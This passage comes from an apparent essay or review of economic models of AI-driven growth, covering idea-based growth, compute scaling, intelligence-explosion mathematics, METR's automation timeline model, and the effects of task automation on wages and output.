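Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. Parents don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A policy such as a child subsidy can correct this and put the economy on a path where population and income both grow forever. But in his calibration, once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet, because new people would add too little to the stock of ideas to justify more births.

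He doesn't offer this as a forecast. Groups with high fertility might come to make up more of the population, or medicine might greatly reduce mortality. He also mentions that AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising.

### Roodman's random-growth model

Economic output can speed up growth by supporting more births, and also by funding research, schools and machines. Roodman therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His series begins with four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion.

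Roodman fitted an equation in which the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, while random shocks continually push output up or down. Because a shock such as a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output, the same equation can generate many different histories. He simulated 10,000 of them, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

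When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median path reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. He calculated that probability assuming the equation is correct, so it shows only how strongly the equation leads to explosion.

Roodman found clear signs that the equation is incomplete. He fitted it repeatedly to the data up to a given date and compared its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. On the smooth curve behind the 2047 date, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from $73.6 trillion in 2019.

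His data don't independently support Kremer, either. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of the series is largely population multiplied by a roughly constant dollar income per person.

Roodman also built a version without random shocks in which the economy invests its output in labour, capital, skills and technology. If the first three double, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to invest in the next round. Solow's model avoids this explosive growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

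Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because his equations assume that inventions spread instantly, while real ones take time. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. That version also unrealistically assumes that people never change their behaviour as resources run down. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could spike or plunge, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

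### Replacing missing researchers with AI

In the idea equation, new ideas come from research effort, which AI labour could in principle supply. Jones notes that the world has fewer than ten million full-time researchers. If there were exactly ten million, their number fell by 1% a year, and one unit of AI labour did the work of one researcher, AI would have to supply the equivalent of about 10 million researchers by year 50 for total research effort to grow by 1% a year. Sustaining 2% income growth with λ = 1 and β = 3 would require research effort to grow by about 6% a year, and AI would then have to supply the equivalent of some 190 million researchers by year 50. The AI workforce in the first section's example, which starts at eight million and doubles every year, would pass that number in under five years.

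The growth of AI labour matters more than its initial size. A fixed number of AI researchers would raise the level of technology, but growth would still fade. In the minimal model, whether AI labour keeps growing depends on the threshold. With a = 1 and population shrinking by 1% a year, compute per person settles at about 2.2 units. Total compute then shrinks with the population, and the Empty Planet result returns. With a = 2, compute keeps growing even as the population shrinks.

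All this assumes that AI can do every part of a researcher's job. If some parts still need people, the shrinking human workforce could continue to hold back growth. Even a complete replacement would restore only the flow of ideas, so income per person would keep rising, but for a shrinking number of people.

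## How compute growth drives AI capability

If AI fills in for missing researchers, ideas keep coming at a steady rate only while the amount of AI labour keeps growing. AI labour is the stock of compute multiplied by *a*, the work each unit of compute can do, which was fixed in the minimal model. In the models below, *a* rises, partly because AI systems improve the algorithms that later systems run on, and growth can then be faster than exponential.

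### From chips to workers

The usual way to turn compute into AI labour is a division:

number of AI workers = available compute / compute needed to run one worker

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^29 operations over 100 days. Its chips must perform about 2.3 × 10^22 operations per second, and once training ends, they can run copies of the model. If each copy needs 10^15 operations per second, the common estimate for a human brain, the chips could run 23 million copies at once. Running around the clock, these copies would work as many hours as 97 million people on a 40-hour week.

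Another method estimates the number of workers from the amount of text they produce. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. With 10 trillion parameters and ten tokens a second per worker, the same chips could run 116 million workers. If the model had to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning where a person needs one, the number would fall to 116,000. The hardware is the same in all three cases, so most of the uncertainty is about what counts as a worker.

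In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated the number of AI agents from the supply of hardware and the speed of real models. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of chips. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run at once. Running nonstop, agents based on today's most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

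The hours agents work don't directly measure their output, because agents work faster than people and the quality of their work varies. A model that multiplies chips by workers per chip also assumes there is paying work for every agent, but there may not be enough. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers are on course for roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenues keep growing fivefold a year.

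### How fast compute is growing

Growth in quarterly sales of computing power has slowed since 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Josh You reports this as a doubling every nine months in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

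Growth in the installed stock has slowed too. In January 2026, Epoch AI put it at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest annual figure is 2.6-fold. At that rate, about 60% of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. So even if sales stopped rising and every later year brought the same amount of new compute, the stock would grow by 62% in the next year, then 38%, then 28%.

The amount of AI labour depends on how many agents the compute stock can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), finds that the capacity for inference, which means running trained models, grew much faster than the stock itself. The stock grew 2.6×, so an average unit of compute could do about 77% more inference than a year earlier. The standard measure of compute, peak 8-bit operations per second, does not capture this gain.

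How long such growth can last depends partly on spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. For sales of computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must therefore have risen by about 68% a year. Chip spending can't outgrow the whole economy forever. If it grew by 3% a year instead, sales of computing power would double about every 19 months rather than every nine.

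Training runs face a similar limit. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, almost twice as fast as the world's stock of compute. If the largest training run used 1% of that stock today, and runs didn't get longer, the largest run would need all of the world's compute in about seven years at these rates. A single company's compute can also grow faster than the world's for a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, but a company can't keep that up once it owns most of the world's chips.

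### More copies and better copies

Doubling the number of chips can more than double what AI produces, because a developer can use the extra chips both to run twice as many copies of a model and to train a better one. Doubling the number of people doesn't bring this gain, because each person has to be trained separately.

Epoch AI measures the effect using a trade-off between training and inference. A developer can often spend less on training and get the same performance by spending more on inference, for example by letting the model reason step by step or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Suppose that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10^c times as much inference compute to compensate. If output also doubles whenever a developer runs twice as many copies, then

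output = constant × I × T^c

where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute then produces four times the output.

To see what this does to growth, Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI makes chips and chips are the only capital. Half of the K chips run models that make more chips, and the other half add to training compute. With c = 1 and both stocks starting at 1, the equations are

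change in K = ½ × K × T

change in T = ½ × K

The number of chips is 1.9 after one unit of time, 6.3 after two and 399 after three. It becomes infinite at 3.14. Each time K doubles, T eventually doubles too, which doubles the growth rate of K.

The minimal model used the same reinvestment but kept *a* fixed, so its growth settled at a constant percentage rate. Here, each unit of compute becomes more productive as training accumulates. Epoch AI's equations also leave out wear and assume that extra output doesn't lower prices, so they overstate how easily growth could accelerate.

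Each technique for trading training compute against inference compute typically works over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that this alone doesn't remove the increasing returns, because a developer can scale training and inference up together and keep the ratio between them within a narrow band. But any piece of work requires some minimum amount of compute. If the formula held forever, a token would eventually require less than one operation, which is impossible. Increasing returns can therefore last for only a limited number of doublings.

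### When AI does the research on AI

Better algorithms can also raise capability with the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from Jones's idea equation, with A as the computational efficiency of AI. In the notation of the previous section, it is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the research, effort is the amount of AI labour, which is compute times efficiency:

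R = C × A

Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held constant, δC^λ is a fixed number, k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^r. The growth exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. A doubling of efficiency doubles AI labour, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. It also makes the remaining problems harder, which slows each further percentage gain by a factor of 2^β. If the speedup is larger than the slowdown, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

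The runs below start at a capability of 1 and use k = 0.5 a year.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After a year, the runs differ so little that measurement error could hide the difference. Jones's values for the whole US economy, λ = 1 and β = 3, would give r = −1 and slower-than-linear growth. Those values may be a poor guide to AI research, where progress has been far faster than in the overall economy.

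Ord's model describes an explosion of labour, since A measures how cheaply AI can do a researcher's work and not how intelligent it is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend research time making itself more intelligent. He notes, however, that assuming only AI labour is a simplification, and that a fuller model would include both human and AI researchers.

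Holding compute constant leaves out the growth described above, which matters most when r is below 1. Suppose compute grows at rate g. Efficiency then tends towards a steady growth rate of

λg/(β − λ)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, efficiency eventually grows as fast as compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so does efficiency, and AI labour grows 6.8-fold. For human researchers, the corresponding growth rate is λn/β, where n is population growth. With the same λ and β, 1% population growth gives only 0.5% a year. Compute replaces population as the source of long-run growth, and if compute stops growing, efficiency growth fades.

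### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With a power of A on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a product of the formula. More generally, let dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which capability becomes infinite:

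t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite and f(A) stays positive throughout, capability reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls the finite total the blow-up condition. When r = 1.5, the first doubling in the table takes 1.17 years, the next 0.83 and the next 0.59. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

Now take f(A) = k·A·log(A). This grows faster than A itself, so capability eventually outruns every exponential. But its doubling times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite. The solution is

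A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

Capability must start above 1, because log(1) is zero and capability would not grow from there. If it starts at 2 and k = 0.5, it reaches 168 after four years, compared with 15 under exponential growth. After ten years it has 45 digits, but it stays finite at every date.

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, perhaps because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, thought A log A more plausible than a higher power of A because it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. But this growth rate holds only under narrow conditions, since even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would bring growth back down.

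Accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can't establish that it holds.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Replacing A with its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Some measures can reach infinity without implying unlimited capability. For example, a system that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between failures and a reliability of 100%. Ord says METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because an infinite horizon would mean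 only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark.

### Generation time

In differential equation models, each improvement starts helping with research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design and train a better model before it can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

Written as a differential equation, the rule "add A² to A", starting from 1, reaches infinity after one unit of time. Applied in steps, it gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which is extremely fast growth but still finite. The first section treated missing the explosion as a flaw of simulating with one-year steps. In Ord's view, the steps are real and the differential equation is misleading. If generation time is fixed, or can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many improvements happen before any given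 date, so capability stays finite.

A singularity therefore needs infinitely many trips round the loop in a finite time. Suppose the first trip takes a year and the nth takes 1/n years. A hundred trips take 5.2 years, 10,000 take 9.8, and the total grows without limit. If the nth trip takes 1/n² years instead, all of them are over in 1.64 years. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the trip times add up to a finite number and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The improvements don't have to get larger, since adding 1 to capability on every trip gives an infinite total.

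Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model is the classic example. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research. Once speed has doubled, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These doubling times add up to four years, so speed would become infinite by then. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed instead reaches 32 times its starting level after four years and then grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, reaching 512 times after five.

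Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. The generation time is decades for the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for the main stage of training a model, and seconds for the software scaffold around it. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

Ord discusses a related argument from a 2025 paper that Eth and Davidson wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that if AI keeps finding ways to speed up training, each new model arrives sooner than the last, and better software alone could produce runaway growth on existing chips. They don't suggest that training time could keep falling indefinitely.

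The path Ord finds plausible begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, generation time falls and growth accelerates. When generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off near some ceiling. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data could set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence.

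Progress could still be fast even if AI didn't change the shape of the curve. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without it.

### Several loops at once

AI research can improve more than algorithms. Ord cites *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek on feedback between fields of research. According to Ord, AI in the paper's model can do research as well as a person, and A again stands for computational efficiency.

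An example with two fields shows why feedback between them matters. Suppose AI researchers work on algorithms and on chip design, and progress in either raises the amount of AI labour available to both. Let λ be the same in each, with difficulty β₁ for algorithms and β₂ for chips. Working through the equations, growth is hyperbolic if

λ/β₁ + λ/β₂ > 1

With algorithms alone, the condition is λ/β₁ > 1, which is the same as r > 1. If λ = 0.6, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1.2, then λ/β₁ = 0.6 and λ/β₂ = 0.5. Growth from either loop alone would fade, but the ratios sum to 1.1, so growth explodes when both loops operate. Researchers who measure only software could therefore fail to predict the explosion.

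Chips may even pass the threshold unaided. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β for chips is only 0.2, so any λ above 0.2 would be enough if AI could carry out all the research. But chips have a longer generation time than software. Factories have to produce each new design, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Hardware could therefore have a high growth exponent and still contribute little in the first few years, while software, with a lower exponent, goes through many rounds of improvement.

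### METR's eight-parameter model

The models described so far assume that AI does either all of the research or none of it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, models the period when AI does part of it. It simplifies the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of those parameters describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considers time horizons too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value, so he left them out.

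In the notation used above, METR's main equation is

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and α and ζ are the weights on labour and compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half of all tasks, people can spend twice as long on each of the rest, and labour counts double. If AI does 99%, labour counts a hundredfold. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it, which is a deliberately conservative assumption.

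Kwa's starting values, described as educated guesses, are that in January 2026 algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The model takes growth in compute as given, at 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and less afterwards.

In most runs, algorithmic efficiency rises at least a thousandfold and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035, about three years after the median date for 99% automation. Algorithmic efficiency still grows more slowly than exponentially.

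The growth exponent explains why. Late in a run, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the effect of human labour by 2^v, where v is the speed of automation. The exponent is then

r = 1 + αv − β

METR's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, v between 0.24 and 0.67, and β between 0.3 and 1. Even the most favourable combination gives r = 0.93. The runs are fast because they start fast and compute keeps growing, and an exponent below 1 does little to slow them within ten years. The starting growth rate is therefore more informative about the 2030s than whether r is above or below 1.

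Diminishing returns and the speed of automation affect the date most. With β at 0.9, the median moves to about 2034. The date falls after 2036 only if both parameters take pessimistic values, progress stalls, or people deliberately slow it. Kwa doubts that anyone could test the model on data from before 2026, because AI did so little of the research then. He also puts little weight on the exact date.

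### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each has a thousandth as much compute as before to test ideas with. Ord's version of the idea equation leaves this problem out because it has no separate term for experiments.

METR's equation includes experiments through C^ζ, and labour accounts for only 12% to 35% of the combined exponent, with compute making up the rest. If AI did all the research and the number of chips were fixed, the growth exponent would be 1 + α − β, or about 0.56 with each parameter in the middle of its range. It would exceed 1 only if α were near the top of its range and β near the bottom, so full automation would probably not be enough for a software explosion.

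One reply is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If a new training method needs half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Efficiency then multiplies the compute used for experiments as well as the supply of AI labour, and the exponent becomes

r = 1 + α + ζ − β

With the same middle values, this is 1.25. Whether growth fades or explodes can therefore depend on one disputed step, whether algorithmic progress effectively increases the compute available for experiments.

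The reply's strength depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they have to test ideas at the scale of the best current system, they may use a more efficient method to build a larger system instead of running more experiments. The evidence in the first section that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale counts against the reply but doesn't refute it, since researchers can still learn a good deal from small runs.

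A stricter version of the bottleneck puts a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. METR uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which multiplies powers of labour and compute, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. In the AI Futures Model, labour and compute substitute for each other slightly less easily, with a median substitution parameter of −0.15, where zero would be Cobb–Douglas. The table shows how much extra labour speeds up research when compute is fixed and labour has a weight of one-quarter.

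| Increase in research labour | Speed-up, Cobb–Douglas | Speed-up, parameter of −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100-fold | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10,000-fold | 10 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 6.8 |

Kwa answers that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models, so the choice of formula hardly affects his results. The table mostly supports this, since the two columns are close at 10-fold and still fairly close at 100-fold. They diverge at the much larger increases that a software explosion would involve, so his answer is a better defence of a forecast for the early 2030s than of any claim about later years.

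He also points out that the stock of chips isn't fixed. In METR's slower runs, which reach 99% automation around 2034 or 2035, compute per human or AI coder stays near today's level. It falls in the fastest runs, so compute limits research most when AI labour grows fastest. With the parameter at −0.15, even unlimited AI labour would speed up research only 6.8-fold, and after that research effort could grow only as fast as compute.

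## People and AI as substitutes or complements in production

A shortage of people could hold back the whole economy, just as a shortage of compute can hold back AI research. The minimal model rules this out by adding people's output to compute's. In practice, people and AI can be complements. For example, more AI architects would do little to increase construction if there were too few people to lay bricks.

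Economists measure how easily one input can take another's place by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let N be human labour and M be AI labour, which is aC in the minimal model. The usual formula with an adjustable elasticity is

Y = (½N^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If σ is infinite, ρ is 1 and output is (N + M)/2, which is the minimal model's sum in different units. As σ approaches 1, output approaches the square root of N × M. If σ is 0.5, output is 2NM/(N + M).

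The table keeps human labour at 1 and increases only AI labour.

| AI labour | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between people and AI, a hundredfold increase in AI labour almost doubles output, and no amount of AI can more than double it. Human work is essential in this case, and its fixed supply limits output. With infinite σ, people are optional and output keeps rising as AI labour grows. With σ = 1, output would be zero without people, yet a fixed number of people can support unlimited output. Output therefore has a ceiling only when σ is below 1, and that ceiling can be very high when σ is just below 1. At σ = 0.9, it is 512 times initial output.

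Of the three cases, σ = 0.5 gives the smallest rise in output but leaves workers with the largest share of it. Suppose each worker is paid what one more worker would add to output, and AI labour goes from 1 to 100. With σ = 0.5, the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.96 and people's share of output rises from 50% to 99%. With σ = 1, the wage rises from 0.5 to 5 and the share stays at 50%. With infinite σ, the wage stays at 0.5 and the share falls to 1%.

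### Automating one task at a time

Models with a single elasticity of substitution between people and AI represent all human work as one input. Task models instead divide work into many tasks, which AI takes over one by one. AI and people can replace each other completely within an automated task, but different tasks are usually complements. The same AI system can therefore compete with a bookkeeper and raise the demand for a plumber.

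In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, an early example, growth jumps once robots become worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain that the model's machines start with the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people and eventually do most jobs. They put the later growth rate at around 40% a year, roughly the pace at which computers improve. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys 41% more of it each year.

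Until AI can do every task, the remaining tasks limit output. Suppose all tasks are equally important, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, AI labour is unlimited in every automated task, and output with no automation is 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output if displaced workers stay idle | Maximum output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
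| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

If f is the automated share, the ceilings are 1/(1 − f) and 1/(1 − f)². Moving people to the remaining tasks helps because at 90% automation ten times as many people can work on each one. As in Zeira's model, the last few tasks matter most. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling in the last column a hundredfold, as much as automating the first 90% did.

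### When wages rise and when they collapse

Machines are not unlimited, and their number determines what happens to wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that labour stays scarce, and wages stay above what a machine earns, only if

machines per worker > f/(1 − f)

The next table uses their formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and ten machines per worker, where each machine can do one person's work in an automated task.

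| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Automation raises wages by making production more efficient, but lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, the crowding effect is larger, so further automation lowers wages. At 91%, so few tasks are left that some people have to do automated tasks alongside machines. Wages then collapse to what a machine earns, even though about a tenth of tasks still need people.

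Building more machines makes labour scarce again, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. With their parameter values, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Let h be the percentage of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. If h is no more than 9%, wages eventually grow at twice h. If h is between 9% and 18%, they grow at twice the difference between 18% and h, so faster automation slows wage growth. If h is above 18%, wages collapse to what a machine earns and stay there.

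Their simulations cover four cases. When AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep up. When AI can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18%. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three years. In the last case, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start growing again around year nine, once there are enough machines to make people scarce.

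Korinek and Suh keep the workforce constant and give all labour and capital to one representative household. This household gets richer when wages collapse because it also owns the machines, but a person with only their labour to sell would not. The paper also considers reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even after AI can do them. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing.

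### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can do any job given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics.

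All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model. If only people did some of it, its price would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until using compute became cheaper. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute. Leaving that work aside, long-run output is

Y = A × (Q + compute needed to replace all workers)

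where Q is the stock of compute and A is the output from each unit. This is the minimal model's simple sum again, and it holds however strongly the tasks complement each other at the start. The elasticity shapes the transition, but the end point depends on whether AI can do every essential task at a finite cost. Restrepo assumes that it can.

The formula also caps wages. If the compute needed to replace a worker could produce $50,000 a year elsewhere, no employer will pay that worker more than $50,000, even if the economy is a thousand times larger than today's. Labour's share of output therefore falls to zero as the economy grows.

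Once the essential work is automated, labour's share could fall quickly. If replacing one person takes 10^15 operations per second, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10^24, about 8,000 times Restrepo's figure for the economy's current computing capacity. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI compute recently did, labour's maximum share would be 50% after nine years and 1% after fourteen. At 10^18 operations per second per person, the top of Restrepo's range, both dates would be about seven years later.

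Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their work must be worth at least as much as before. He accepts that this argument fails if workers also need a scarce resource such as land, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

This guarantee is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. In the table above, wages fall from 4.7 to 1, their starting level with no automation. Restrepo's starting point is likewise an economy with no compute. Today's wages already reflect a lot of automation, so his result doesn't rule out a large fall from their current level.

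Individual workers' wages can fall even when total wages rise. If compute limits automation, automation is gradual and total wages keep rising. If algorithms are the limit, a breakthrough can automate a task immediately, and workers who have no other task to move to take a sudden pay cut.

### GATE

Calibrated models use estimates in place of these illustrative numbers. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in compute drives automation, automation raises world output, and part of that output pays for more compute. During automation, output in the model grows at 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year.

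The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), starts world output at $110 trillion and assumes AI can initially do 10% of tasks. Full automation requires a training run of about 10^36.5 operations, after adjusting for better algorithms. The default value of ρ between tasks is −0.65, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which is roughly the middle of published estimates for the whole economy. The workforce starts at 3.6 billion and grows by 0.25% a year, regardless of income.

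In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default run can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when the automated share is between 50% and 70%.

Growth in GATE can be fast even while people still do most tasks, as a rough calculation with the default elasticity shows. Suppose AI labour is plentiful in all automated tasks, and displaced workers move to the others. Raising the automated share from 10% to 30% then increases output by 51%, even with no new buildings or other conventional capital. That is about 15% a year if the change takes three years, but only 2% a year if it takes twenty. Much of the early growth in GATE therefore comes from the speed of automation, and a one-off gain of this kind can look like a permanently higher growth rate while it lasts.

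GATE has no wages or prices. A planner chooses investment to maximise the consumption of a representative household, so the model can't show who would receive the output. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which biases its growth rates downward, and assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots, which biases them upward. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on these assumptions and doesn't present them as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho call the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

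### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme policies. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, it can also replace them. The production functions are

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × N)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (N + ωM))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is technology, M is the number of AI agents and ω is the work each agent does compared with a person. Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 1,000 times with both versions, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. Across these runs, an agent does the work of one to ten people, the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of output on new compute, and the number of agents that a unit of compute can support varies a thousandfold.

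| Result | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster on average, and 2.6 points faster at the median. By 2045 its economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs pull that figure up. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.65 times as large. In 2% of runs, where agents are scarce and not very productive, Tool World does slightly better.

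Sytsma makes agents perfect substitutes for people to give an upper bound, and notes that Tool World is slower by construction because human population limits it. How much slower it is depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can support, and he has no direct evidence for that number. He also assumes that agents are safe and that there are no transition costs.

Population follows the same US projection in both worlds, with growth slowing from 0.7% to 0.5% a year. The model doesn't cover how income is distributed or who owns the agents. It fixes labour's share of output at 65%, but "labour" in Agent World includes the agents, so people could receive much less than that.

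### A model limited to cognitive work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes wages and unemployment in its model of the United States. The model runs only to 2030 and lets AI automate cognitive tasks but not physical ones, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. In its three scenarios, AI raises output in 2030 by 1.6%, 8% or 32% compared with an economy without it. The scenarios are not predictions, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

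In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other jobs. As the elasticity of 0.5 implies, people who do what AI cannot do become more valuable, but an office worker can't quickly become an electrician to earn the higher wage.

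### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. An economy can build AI workers but not people, and all three of their arguments for explosive growth rely on this difference.

The speed of automation drives much of the early growth in GATE. Another factor is the low cost of AI workers. By one estimate, hardware able to match a brain costs about $15,000. If AI running on it is as productive as an average US worker, the economy can grow more than 30% a year by investing only a fifth of its output, which many countries already do. But by the same formula, if an AI worker cost $50,000, that growth would require investing 46% of output.

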